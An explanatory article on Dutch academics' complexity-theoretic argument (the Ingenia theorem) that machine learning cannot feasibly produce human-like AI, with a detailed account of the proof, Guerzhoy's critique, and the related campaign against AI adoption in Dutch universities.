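# Dutch academic criticism of AGI claims and AI hype, and its bearing on extinction risk

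## Who are the Dutch critics, and what are they arguing against?

Since 2023, a group of cognitive scientists around Radboud University in Nijmegen has argued that the usual way of building AI cannot produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) in any realistic amount of time, and that people who call AGI inevitable are making a mathematical mistake. AGI is AI that can handle the full range of problems people can handle, and several large companies say they are building it. Some of the same scientists lead a campaign against AI products in Dutch universities. Arguments that AI could wipe out humanity usually start from the arrival of something like AGI, so the group has also become part of the Dutch debate about extinction risk.

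The fullest version of their argument is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024). Three of the six authors work in the Netherlands. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest are professor and associate professor of computational cognitive science in the same department at Radboud, and van Rooij is also affiliated with Aarhus University in Denmark. Ronald de Haan is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam. Of the other three, Federico Adolfi works at a neuroscience institute in Frankfurt and at the University of Bristol, Antonina Kolokolova is a computer scientist at Memorial University of Newfoundland in Canada, and Patricia Rich is a philosopher at the University of Bayreuth in Germany. "Dutch critics" is therefore a loose label that fits the campaign better than the mathematics.

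### The claims they oppose

Nearly all current AI comes from machine learning. Engineers choose a type of program with a very large number of adjustable settings, rather than writing out the rules of a task themselves. A training procedure then changes the settings until the program's output fits a large collection of examples. For a chatbot, the examples are mostly text that people wrote.

According to van Rooij and colleagues, the dominant view in the field is that this method is a "royal road to AGI". They cite OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Google DeepMind's website, and a paper in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in the model GPT-4. They say the industry claims that AGI is inevitable if progress continues at its present pace, and that it will arrive soon.

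Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who says the search for AGI is bound to succeed in practice must be able to prove that a feasible procedure exists and that they have it. Hardly any technology forecast would pass that test, and a company that merely thinks AGI likely by 2035 has not claimed that it is inevitable. That disagreement alone would be small, but the group also draws a much bolder conclusion, that any system built "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of a mind. They have not softened their position since. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a 2026 Radboud University press release, van Rooij said that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition".

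The critics object to an optimism that is older than the AI companies. They quote Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1957 that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems the human mind had taken on.

The authors usually write "human(-like or -level)", but the two terms mean different things. A human-level system performs as well as people do, while a human-like system behaves the way people do. A chess engine can beat every grandmaster without playing like a human, and a program that reproduced a ten-year-old's spelling mistakes would be very human-like but spell poorly. The formal definition in the 2024 paper concerns likeness, because a program scores when it does something that a human might do in the same situation.

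The critics say machines won't match human minds, yet they accept computationalism, the view that human cognition is a form of computation, or at least that scientists can understand it as one. For the sake of argument, they also grant that a program that behaves as humans do exists somewhere in the space of possible programs. They reject the inference that engineers can therefore find it, borrowing a line from the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "possible in principle bakes no bread". They also reject what they call makeism, the belief that people can build cognition and that building it is enough (some would say necessary) to explain it.

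The paper's title comes from this side of the argument. In 1983 Simon gave AI two goals: to make computers do smart things so that people don't have to, and to simulate people on computers to find out how people work. Van Rooij and her co-authors want the second goal, or at least the theoretical work around it, to be central again. They think engineering has crowded it out.

### Why they reached for complexity theory

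Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that deals with the gap between what is possible in principle and what is possible in practice. Its basic question is how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Let n be the size of the problem, such as the number of items in a list. A method that needs n² steps has polynomial growth, meaning the number of steps rises no faster than some fixed power of n. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps has exponential growth, and each extra item doubles the work.

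| n | n² | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1,100,000,000,000,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A computer that takes a billion steps a second finishes the 10,000 steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second. The exponential method would take it 13 days at n = 50 and about 40 trillion years at n = 100. Even a machine a thousand times faster would only reach n = 60 in the time the old one took for n = 50. Theorists therefore call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, and intractable otherwise.

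It is very hard to prove that no fast method exists for a problem, so theorists mostly argue by comparing problems. For example, suppose we have a list of n whole numbers, some positive and some negative, and want to know whether any selection from it adds up to zero. We can check a proposed selection with one sum, but finding one may mean going through nearly all 2ⁿ selections, and nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth on every list. Problems like this, where a correct answer is quick to check, make up the class NP. (P is the class of problems that some method solves in polynomial time.) An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, in the sense that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for the whole class. Nobody has proved that such methods don't exist, but van Rooij (2015) writes in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*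 that computer scientists generally believe they don't, and that cognitive scientists don't contest this assumption.

NP-hardness, however, concerns the worst cases. As van Rooij wrote in the same paper, every method will need more than polynomial time on *some* inputs, infinitely many of them, but many others can still be easy.

Van Rooij had been applying these ideas to psychology for years before the debate about chatbots. Brains are finite and people have to act in time, so a theory that requires people to solve an intractable problem whenever they plan a meal or follow a conversation is probably wrong. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, Van Rooij (2008) defended that constraint but thought that requiring polynomial time was too strict. She preferred the looser standard of "fixed-parameter" tractability, which roughly allows a method's running time to grow very quickly with some feature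 of the problem, as long as that feature stays small.

By 2015 she could cite intractable theories of perception, language, reasoning, categorisation, decision making and motor planning, from every major school of cognitive science. She advised narrowing these theories rather than abandoning them. An NP-hard theory of a human capacity may cover too much, including situations outside that capacity, and a narrower version may be tractable and still quite general. A sceptic of her later work can use the same reasoning to argue that learning to imitate people might be intractable across all conceivable patterns of behaviour but feasible for the patterns that humans produce. Guerzhoy (2024) makes an objection of this kind in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*.

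The 2024 paper builds more directly on *How hard is cognitive science?* by Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in which the problem solver is the scientist. A fictional Dr. Conjectura has an error-free list of situations and what somebody did in each, and wants to describe the process behind the behaviour. If the description can be any length, then for some of the languages Dr. Conjectura might write it in, no algorithm solves the problem. If the description has to fit in an article or a book, algorithms exist, but in general none that run in polynomial time. Settling for a description that fits only half of the data doesn't help. If Dr. Conjectura found a good explanation by luck, however, a quick test against the data would confirm it.

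Three of the four authors, Rich, de Haan and van Rooij, later worked on the 2024 paper, and its argument is clearly similar. It replaces the scientist with an engineer, Dr. Ingenia. She has the same kind of error-free pairs of situation and behaviour, and a similar limit on length, but she wants a program that behaves like the people in the data. The paper finds that this too is intractable, a result it calls the Ingenia theorem.

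The 2024 paper is more pessimistic than the 2021 one, though. When Dr. Conjectura asks in 2021 whether the work is hopeless, Rich and colleagues reply "I wouldn't say hopeless", and recommend that many researchers try many different approaches, since no fixed procedure will do. In 2024, a theorem of much the same type leads to "astronomically unlikely". Perhaps the change is fair because a whole human mind is a much bigger target than a theory in psychology. But intractability alone doesn't account for it, because both problems are intractable and scientists still manage to explain things.

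### Three claims that people run together

In the public debate these scientists, and those who answer them, are often arguing about several things at once:

- AGI is infeasible. Machine learning will not produce human-level AI in any realistic amount of time.
- Present AI is oversold. The products do less than their makers say, or do it less reliably.
- Universities should resist AI products, in teaching above all.

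Van Rooij and Guest hold all of these views, and they use infeasibility to support the charge of overselling. They argue that if nobody can build the real thing, then whatever a company presents as nearly the real thing must be a decoy, their word for a system that looks like a mind but doesn't work or behave like one.

Readers can accept some of the critics' claims without accepting the rest. Someone who thinks Guerzhoy has the stronger argument about the theorem can still want chatbots kept out of first-year essays. A person who is sure that AGI is impossible may use a chatbot for programming every day. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 may still find today's advertising full of nonsense, and if AGI frightens them, they have their own reason not to want universities paying the companies that are building it.

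The campaign's main document, the open letter *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (Guest, van Rooij and colleagues, 2025), supports this. In it, 31 academics address the Dutch universities. They include a microbiologist, a professor of literature, a lecturer in pedagogy and the 2024 paper's three Netherlands-based authors. They list that paper among the letter's resources but never mention AGI in the body of the letter. Their case rests on scientific integrity, independence from industry and students' loss of skills, so a flaw in the theorem would not affect it.

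The infeasibility claim matters most for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Roughly, the worry is that AI systems more capable than people might pursue goals nobody intended and take control for good. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that Otto Barten founded in Amsterdam in 2021, tries to bring such risks into the public debate. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in 2023, campaigns for an international halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems.

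### From the preprint to the talk shows

The main events so far, in order:

- August 2023: van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2023) post the first version of *Reclaiming AI* as a preprint. They revise it until June 2024.
- September 2024: the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* publishes the paper on the 27th. Radboud University puts out a press release headed "Don't believe the hype: AGI is far from inevitable".
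- November 2024: Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replies that the proof does not establish its conclusion.
- June 2025: the open letter to the Dutch universities appears on the 27th. By November 2026 it has 2,078 signatures.
- September 2025: eighteen academics, most of them authors of the letter, expand its case into a long paper, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*.
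- November 2025: the campaigners take aim at Brussels, with an open letter that calls on the European Commission to retract its "unscientific AI hype".
- 2026: van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds or as theories of the mind.
- September 2026: van Rooij and ten others write to the magazine *Vrij Nederland* about extinction.

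That last letter responded to a television appearance on 10 September, when the technology commentator Alexander Klöpping talked on the show *Eva* about the chance that AI will exterminate humanity. The signatories complain that nobody ever gives a basis for the 10 percent figure they took him to have in mind. Their letter does not mention intractability. They include Antal van den Bosch, a professor in Utrecht who develops AI, and they accept that AI may be able to produce powerful code. But they object that an incident with language models is a long way from a machine that tries to escape, that people can monitor and cut off the ordinary software and network connections such a system depends on, and that television gives one man without the right expertise too much room to explain the subject to the country.

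## What does the Ingenia theorem say, and how is it proved?

The Ingenia theorem applies to any method, present or future, that learns from samples of behaviour and writes a program of limited size. If such a method must do at least slightly better than random guessing, whatever the behaviour is, it needs more than polynomial time, unless most computer scientists are wrong about how hard NP problems are. Van Rooij and colleagues prove this by showing that a fast method would also solve a different problem that earlier work had shown to be NP-hard.

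### Dr. Ingenia's working conditions

The authors make Dr. Ingenia's job as easy as they can. She has access, "magically and at no cost", to every learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many error-free pairs of situation and behaviour as she has time for, and none of them contains an irrelevant detail.

Real engineers have nothing like this. They mostly scrape text and pictures from the internet, and they don't know exactly who produced each item or what situation prompted it. They also can't be sure where one piece of behaviour ends and the next begins.

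The theorem also requires very little of her. Her method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible. The program it produces only has to behave as a human might slightly more often than a program that picks its behaviour at random. And because the proof assumes computationalism for the sake of argument, she can be sure that a suitable program exists, since the process in people's heads that generated the data is one.

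They make these generous assumptions because they want a lower bound. They argue that if even the easy version of the task takes an unrealistic amount of time, the messy real version takes at least as long.

### AI-by-Learning as a formal problem

Dr. Ingenia's task becomes a mathematical problem once situations and behaviours are written as strings of bits (zeros and ones). A situation s has n bits, so there are 2ⁿ possible situations. A behaviour b has m bits, where m is fixed.

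| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | The situation-behaviour distribution: how often each situation occurs and how people respond to it |
| n | The length of a situation in bits, a measure of its complexity |
| B | All the behaviours anyone could write down in m bits |
| B_s | The behaviours a human might display in situation s, which are never all of B |
| A | The program Dr. Ingenia produces; A(s) is what it does in situation s |
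| K | The maximum length of that program |
| δ(n) | The smallest probability with which her method must succeed |
| ε(n) | The margin by which the program must beat chance |

The authors call the problem AI-by-Learning. Dr. Ingenia gets a number K and a way of drawing samples from D. Her method must find a program A, no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

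On the left is the probability that A does something human when a situation comes up at random, with the frequency it has in D. The fraction on the right is chance level, the share of all possible behaviours that are human ones. (For simplicity the authors fix the number of human behaviours. The formula needs that number to be the same in every situation, because otherwise the right-hand side has no single value.)

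A toy example shows how low this bar is. Let n and m both be 2, so that there are four situations and four behaviours. Somebody says hello, asks the time, asks for the salt, or falls over. The possible behaviours are to say hello, look at a watch, pass the salt, or help the person up. If exactly one behaviour is human in each situation, chance level is 1/4. If 70 percent of the situations that occur are hellos, a program that always says hello behaves humanly 70 percent of the time and beats chance by 45 percentage points.

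The formula also does not account for how common a behaviour is. If nine people in ten pass the salt and the tenth refuses, both responses are in B_s, so a program that always refuses scores as well as one that always passes it.

The functions δ(n) and ε(n) can be any non-negligible functions. A function f is non-negligible if there is some power d such that f(n) is at least 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. For example, 1/n and 1/n⁵ are non-negligible, but 1/2ⁿ is not, because it eventually drops below every 1/nᵈ. The margin over chance can therefore shrink towards zero as situations get more complex, provided it shrinks no faster than some 1/nᵈ.

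Dr. Ingenia also chooses the language she writes programs in. It must be able to express at least simple neural networks, logic circuits or an equivalent of finite-state machines (devices with a limited number of internal states). Van Rooij and colleagues think it would be fair to require a language that can express everything a computer can compute, because people can think an unlimited number of different thoughts and can in principle carry out any computation with pen and paper. But the proof works with the weaker requirement.

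The proof also allows every program in the language to run in polynomial time. All the difficulty then lies in finding the program rather than running it, so the theorem is compatible with van Rooij's older thesis that human cognition is itself tractable.

### The problem that was already hard

Theorists usually show that a new problem is hard by proving that a fast method for solving it would also solve an old problem they know to be hard. They call this a reduction. The old problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, which the authors admit has "no special connection to human cognition".

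An instance of Perfect-vs-Chance consists of a size limit k and a way of drawing pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It comes with a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k computes y from x and is never wrong.
2. No program of size at most k, however slow, gets y right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

The task is to say which case holds. The δ in case 2 is a constant between 0 and 1 that comes with Perfect-vs-Chance, while the δ(n) in AI-by-Learning is the success probability of Dr. Ingenia's method. To avoid confusion, the constant is written c here, so case 2 caps accuracy at 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)). The second term is negligible in the sense defined above for every value of c, so in case 2 no short program does meaningfully better than tossing a coin.

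Although the two cases are very different, they can be hard to tell apart. The obvious way to confirm case 1 is to search for the perfect program, but if k is 60 bits, there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ candidate strings of at most that length. A computer that tried a billion a second would need 73 years to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the time.

Nobody is likely to find a much better way. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard under randomised reductions. This means that a fast procedure, which may toss coins, can turn any instance of a problem in NP into an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. For example, the question may be whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to zero. The procedure turns the list into a size limit and a device for drawing pairs. The pairs fall under case 1 if such a selection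 exists and under case 2 otherwise.

The question had been open since 1990, when the theorist Ker-I Ko raised it and proved that no one could answer it with a very common type of argument in complexity theory.

Hirahara's construction resembles encryption. Roughly, each x contains the bit y in scrambled form, split into shares. A program can unscramble a share only if it contains the right key, and the keys are long random strings that nobody can shorten. Only some sets of keys are enough to recover y, and the rest reveal nothing about it. A program's accuracy is therefore perfect if it contains a sufficient set and no better than chance otherwise. Whether a short program exists depends on whether a small set of keys is enough, which is NP-hard to determine.

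The proof covers slightly more than Dr. Ingenia's case needs, because in Hirahara's version of case 2 even programs somewhat longer than the limit fail. The cap on accuracy matters more, because without it van Rooij and colleagues could not have set their bar so low. Most earlier results of this type ruled out learners that beat chance by a constant amount, such as one percentage point at every n, and Hirahara knew of none with a cap as close to one half. The older results would not have ruled out a learner whose margin over chance shrinks like 1/n.

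### The reduction, step by step

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning and received an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. She could treat each x as a situation and each y as a person's behaviour in it. There are two possible behaviours, 0 and 1, so chance level is 1/2. She sets K equal to k and proceeds as follows.

1. She runs her method on samples from the instance. It returns a program A of size at most k.
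2. She tests A on fresh samples and counts how often it gives the right bit. The samples have to be fresh because A may simply have stored the answers to the earlier ones. Testing is quick, since A runs in polynomial time.
3. She repeats the first two steps many times, though only polynomially many.
4. She keeps the program with the best score.
5. If that program does non-negligibly better than chance, she answers "case 1". Otherwise she answers "case 2".

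In case 1 a good program exists, so each run has a probability of at least δ(n) of finding one that beats chance by the required margin. After enough runs, at least one success is almost certain. Allowing her method to fail most of the time therefore doesn't weaken the proof, because she can make up for a low success rate by running it again.

In case 2, whatever her method returns has size at most k, so by the promise it can't do noticeably better than a coin flip. Her tests will show this unless she is unlucky with her samples, and she can make that as rare as she wants by using more of them.

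She would therefore have a fast randomised method for Perfect-vs-Chance and, through Hirahara's result, for everything in NP. She could take the list of whole numbers, convert it into pairs, treat the pairs as human behaviour, and find out whether any selection of the numbers adds up to zero. Hardly any computer scientist believes such a fast method exists, so the proof concludes by contradiction that her learning method can't exist either.

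The argument requires a method that accepts any data, including scrambled bits that no human produced. In the paper's appendix, the method learns "regardless of the distribution", and Guerzhoy locates the flaw here.

### The same steps with numbers

If n is 100 and the constant c is 1/2, then n^(1−c) is the square root of 100, which is 10, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Case 2 therefore caps the accuracy of every short program at 1/2 + 1/1,024, or about 0.501.

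Suppose Dr. Ingenia's method guarantees only the margin ε(n) = 1/n, with success probability δ(n) = 1/n. At n = 100, that means an accuracy of at least 0.51 in one run out of a hundred. This is a very poor learning method, but it is good enough for the proof.

She first has to decide how many times to run it. The probability that r runs all fail is 0.99ʳ, which first drops below 0.01 at r = 459. So about 460 runs give her a 99 percent chance of at least one good program, if one exists.

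Next she needs to tell an accuracy of 0.51 from one of 0.501 by testing. She can put the pass mark halfway, at about 0.5055. A test then misleads her only if the measured score is off by more than 0.00451 in the wrong direction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the probability of that at no more than

e^(−2 × t × 0.00451²)

where t is the number of test samples. With t = 280,000 the exponent is about −11.4, and the probability is about 0.000011. In the worst case, case 2, any of the 460 programs could pass by luck, so she adds up 460 such probabilities and gets about 0.005, or half a percent. (About 264,000 samples would keep the total just under 1 percent.)

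After 460 runs and roughly 129 million tests, she has the right answer about 99 percent of the time in case 1 and more than 99 percent in case 2.

The work grows at a manageable rate. At n = 10,000, with the same 1/n promises, she needs about 46,000 runs and about 3.1 billion test samples per run. The number of runs has grown about as fast as n, and the number of samples per run slightly faster than n². The cap in case 2 is now within 10⁻³⁰ of one half.

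At small n the method can break down. At n = 16 the promised accuracy and the cap are both exactly 0.5625, so no amount of testing would separate the cases. Above 16 there is always a gap between the two values, and the phrase "large enough n" in the definitions excludes small-n exceptions like this one.

### What the proof assumes, and what the size limit does

Van Rooij and colleagues write that Dr. Ingenia faces a problem for which no tractable method "exists or can exist". This depends on the assumption that no efficient randomised algorithm solves NP-hard problems with high probability on every input. The assumption is needed because their reduction and Hirahara's both use random choices, so a fast learner would yield such an algorithm. The assumption implies that P differs from NP, but nobody has shown that P differing from NP implies the assumption. Most theorists believe both, and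 it would be odd to reject the theorem on this ground alone.

The theorem holds however many samples the learner has. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes intractability results of this kind as lower bounds on running time "that hold regardless of sample complexity". In Hirahara's instances, a number of samples roughly proportional to the size limit is enough, in principle, to determine which case holds, and all the difficulty is in the computation. Van Rooij and colleagues say that scaling up would take an astronomical amount of resources, "such as time and number of samples". The proof supports this claim for time but not for samples.

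The proof fails without the size limit K, because in case 2 the promise covers only short programs. If Dr. Ingenia's method could return a long program, that program might predict y very well even though no short one can, and she would wrongly answer "case 1".

This would actually happen. The perfect program in Hirahara's case 1 is very simple. It checks whether a fixed selection of the bits of x contains an odd or even number of ones. Rules of this type are easy to learn. Hirahara points out that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, will find one that fits the data. It is hard to decide whether a much shorter program does the same job.

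Such a rule takes about n bits to write down, with one bit for each position in x to mark whether that position counts. If K were a little larger than n, Dr. Ingenia could therefore solve these instances quickly. So in the instances that make the problem hard, K is smaller than about n, which means the whole program must be shorter than the description of a single situation.

That is very different from machine learning in practice. Van Rooij and colleagues describe K as computer memory, which Dr. Ingenia can buy more of, and they mention neural networks with tens of millions of parameters. Such a network takes many times more memory to store than any picture it classifies. AI-by-Learning requires a method that works for every K, including very small ones, so there is no formal mistake here, but the proof relies only on the small values.

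Some learning problems would still be hard even with plenty of memory. Hirahara recalls that Leslie Valiant, who founded this branch of learning theory, noted in 1984 that learning can be hard even when the program can be any size, so long as it runs in polynomial time. The result assumes that secure encryption exists, which would make some behaviour quick to produce but infeasible to learn. Nobody has based it on NP-hardness instead, and there are known obstacles to doing so. A version of the Ingenia theorem for large programs would therefore need a cryptographic assumption in place of the one about NP.

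### The conclusions the authors draw

Their first conclusion is that AGI is not inevitable. To show that it is inevitable, someone would need a feasible procedure that is guaranteed to find a human-like program, and according to the theorem no such procedure exists.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" also claims that any attempt to scale up to situations of human complexity will consume astronomical resources. This doesn't quite follow from intractability, which rules out polynomial time but not methods that are slower than polynomial without being exponential. For example, a method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs about 19 trillion steps at n = 100, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in under five and a half hours. Many theorists expect NP-hard problems to take exponential time, but that is a stronger assumption. The theorem also doesn't give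 the value of n at which computation becomes infeasible. The paper allows that "trivially simple situations" may be feasible and places human life well beyond them, which is plausible but not proved.

The authors reason that every existing AI system came either from a tractable procedure or from a longer one that somebody cut short, so none can have solved the intractable problem. They conclude that each system must deviate substantially from human behaviour and, however much it improves, will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". They say this fits what researchers observe, since AI systems look human-like in casual tests but not in rigorous ones. In their view, anyone who finds their AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". This argument is also why they call present systems decoys.

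A program can go wrong in exponentially many situations and still go wrong only rarely. With n = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ situations, so a program that failed in one in a million would fail in more than 10²⁴ of them. Most people would still call that program extremely human-like, because it would behave correctly in the other 99.9999% of situations.

But the authors make the much stronger claim that existing systems fail even the low standard in the theorem. If 1,000 replies are possible and 10 of them are replies a human might give, chance level is 1 percent, and a system that fails the standard gives a human reply hardly more often than that. This is hard to believe of chatbots, whose answers look nothing like random strings. Stricter tests could well show that chatbots are less human-like than they seem, but the difference would have to be enormous to bring them down to chance.

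The authors also rule out building a mind in pieces. One reason they give is that capacities such as language, reasoning and perception are already general, because people can apply them to an unlimited range of situations. In their view, the theorem therefore covers each capacity separately. Chess is different because the board and the rules are fixed, and the authors don't object to narrow systems of that type.

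Their second reason is another proof by contradiction. If engineers could feasibly model every part of cognition and feasibly put the parts together, they would have a feasible way to model the whole, which the theorem rules out. So at least one of the two steps must be infeasible.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't show which step fails. It allows that companies could build a convincing model of every separate capacity and get stuck only when they try to combine them. Ruling this out requires the paper's first reason, and both reasons depend on the theorem.

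In their view, if no feasible procedure can produce a mind from data, and if, as Rich and colleagues argued in 2021, none can produce an explanation of one either, then cognitive scientists can't leave the work of explaining the mind to machine learning. Researchers have to develop theories slowly, by working out what each proposed account of a capacity would require and revising the ones that would require too much.

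## Does the theorem show that human-level AI cannot be learned?

No, the Ingenia theorem shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern of behaviour. Some method might still learn the pattern that people follow. Michael Guerzhoy made this objection in a 2024 preprint, and *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published his critique in 2026.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), he accepts that the proof shows that systems like today's language models cannot learn certain functions, even though a computer can quickly produce examples of them. The abstract of the paper containing the proof makes a different claim, about human cognition.

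### Every method fails on something

Van Rooij and colleagues first state AI-by-Learning informally, saying that D comes from the cognition of one person or a finite group of people. The formal version omits this condition and lets D be any distribution the engineer can sample. The proof relies on the omission, because it uses Hirahara's scrambled bits as input to the engineer's method and treats them as behaviour.

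So the proof establishes one statement and the conclusion needs another:

- Proved: for every efficient learning method, there is some distribution on which it fails.
- Needed: on the distribution of human behaviour, every efficient learning method fails.

Even if every learning method fails on some problem, it doesn't follow that there is one problem on which every method fails, still less that producing human-level AI is that problem.

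Computer scientists already knew the proved statement in some form. Hirahara's theorem implies it, and Valiant made a similar point in a 1984 remark about encryption. Van Rooij and colleagues mainly add the interpretation of the strings as situations and behaviours, and no step of the proof depends on it.

A more basic problem is that intractability is a property of a whole collection of problems, so a single target can't be called intractable. Suppose computationalism is true, and let H be the program that produces human behaviour. A method that ignores its samples and simply prints H is extremely fast, and it always succeeds if the size limit K leaves room for H. No engineer can use this method, because nobody knows H, but that doesn't affect the number of steps it takes, which is what complexity theory measures. A theorem about Dr. Ingenia's actual situation would need a collection that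 includes the human distribution and the others she can't yet rule out, but excludes those that nobody would mistake for human behaviour.

### The same proof with photographs

Guerzhoy tests the argument by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each labelled with the object in it. The best-known version has 1,000 possible labels. When photographs replace the situations and labels replace human behaviour, every step of the argument works as before. If a fast method for learning image labels existed, Dr. Ingenia could run it on Hirahara's scrambled bits, test the results on fresh samples, and so solve an NP-hard problem. She would have to conclude that no fast method can learn to label photographs even slightly better than chance, which is 0.1 percent.

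But machines learned this task years ago. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, trained for less than a week, picked the exact label for more than 60 percent of test photographs. Later networks passed 90 percent. Van Rooij and colleagues cite AlexNet themselves as an example of how large a learned program can be.

Guerzhoy's simpler case is a program that tells bright images from dark ones. The program only has to add up the brightness of the pixels and compare the total with a fixed number, so the learning method has one number to find. Given 1,000 labelled photographs, the method can choose any number between the total for the brightest dark photograph and the total for the darkest bright one. On average, the program will then misjudge no more than about one new photograph in 500. The substituted proof would imply that this task is intractable as well.

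| Data | "Situation" | "Behaviour" | Can an efficient method learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirahara's scrambled bits | A string of n bits | 0 or 1 | Not if the program has to be short |
| Bright and dark images | A photograph | Bright or dark | Yes, very easily |
| ImageNet | A photograph | One of 1,000 labels | Yes |
| Human behaviour | Anything that happens to people | Anything people do | The proof doesn't settle it |

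A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 1.6 million bits to store, so photographs are hard to dismiss as the "trivially simple situations" that, according to the paper, machines can learn. If a large n were enough to make learning hopeless, learning from ImageNet would have been hopeless.

A better defence is that ImageNet is a narrow task, like chess, while human cognition is general. That difference may be important, but the proof doesn't use it. The proof relies on the length of the situations, the size of the program, the chance level and the freedom to choose D, all of which are the same for photographs. Showing that generality makes the human case intractable would require a proof that uses generality.

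Van Rooij and Guest give a shorter argument with the same problem in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. They reason that engineers build every AI system in hours, months or years rather than millennia, so no existing system can have people's general capacities. AlexNet's week of training was also far too short to solve an intractable problem, but it was long enough for ImageNet because labelling real photographs isn't intractable.

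Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about satisfiability, or SAT, an NP-hard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. No known method is fast on every formula, but many formulas are easy. For example, setting y to true satisfies "(x or y) and (not-x or y)", and a standard method quickly solves even enormous formulas if no clause has more than two variables. A proof that SAT is NP-hard therefore does not show whether a particular formula is hard, which someone has to determine by examining that formula.

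Some sceptics of complexity arguments go too far. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, claims that complexity theory has nothing practical to offer on the limits of AI or human abilities, because its results mainly concern deterministic and fully general solutions. But Hirahara's result also covers methods that use randomness, and the security of encryption depends on problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key. A similar hardness result about ordinary human behaviour would matter a great deal, but nobody has one.

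### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy argues that the gap will be hard to close. Anyone who wants to prove that human behaviour in particular is unlearnable first has to define "human-like" mathematically, and nobody has done so.

One candidate is the Turing test, which a system passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. Guerzhoy mentions a demanding version, with interactive conversations and expert judges who check knowledge and reasoning. That may be a reasonable way to judge a finished machine, but it is of little use in a proof, which would also need a mathematical description of the human judges.

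The Radboud group's own views suggest that the proof will be hard to repair. Van Rooij and Guest wrote in 2026 that nobody has a computationally tractable account of reasoning, communication, planning or any other general human capacity, and they think that explaining the mind has to be slow. If they are right, the definition that a repaired proof needs won't be available soon. A complete definition would also come close to being a blueprint for human-level AI.

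A less ambitious repair would leave most of human behaviour undefined and look for one part of it that machines provably can't learn. Guerzhoy thinks this would be difficult because the part has to be both unlearnable and interesting.

The most promising candidate comes from van Rooij and colleagues themselves, who point out that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. That includes the computations in Hirahara's construction and encrypting messages by hand. So if secure encryption exists, human behaviour contains patterns that no efficient method could learn from examples. On this view, the proof's freedom to choose D is harmless, because a person could produce any D that a computer can.

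Suppose Ann has memorised a long secret number and uses it to turn messages into code. A learning method could study thousands of her messages alongside the coded versions and still be unable to code the next one. Ann's sister would also fail, but nobody would doubt her intelligence for that. Ann's code is unlearnable, but a machine doesn't have to learn it to be human-level, or even very human-like.

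If Ann's instructions and her secret number are on the table in front of her, they are part of the situation. A program then needs the general skill of following written instructions and doesn't have to discover the code. A program with that skill can be short, since a small fixed program can run any other program it receives. Nobody has proved that machine learning will or won't find this skill in human data. Ann's code was hard to learn because her number was secret, so that difficulty isn't evidence that machine learning will fail to find the skill.

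Another problem with the repair is that people rarely encrypt things by hand, and AI-by-Learning scores a program by how often it behaves humanly, with situations weighted by how often they occur. Because a program needs only a low score to succeed under the theorem, the repair would work only if nearly all human behaviour were hard to learn.

For example, take the earlier case in which 10 of 1,000 possible replies are human and chance level is 1 percent, and suppose that 2 percent of situations are greetings. A program that has learned to return greetings, and otherwise picks a reply at random, behaves humanly in

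0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298

or about 3 percent of situations, which is nearly three times chance level. As long as greetings keep a fixed share of life, however detailed the descriptions of situations become, this very stupid program passes for any margin below about two percentage points. A margin of 1/n, which the definition allows, is that small for every n above 50.

So if D is restricted to human behaviour, the theorem's conclusion looks false, not just unproved. The low bar seems to make the engineers' task easier, but it also makes the theorem hard to apply to people. A bar that really would count as human-like, such as 99 percent of situations, including difficult ones, might be out of reach for machine learning. But the Ingenia theorem wouldn't show that, because its proof gives no reason to think that human behaviour is hard to learn.

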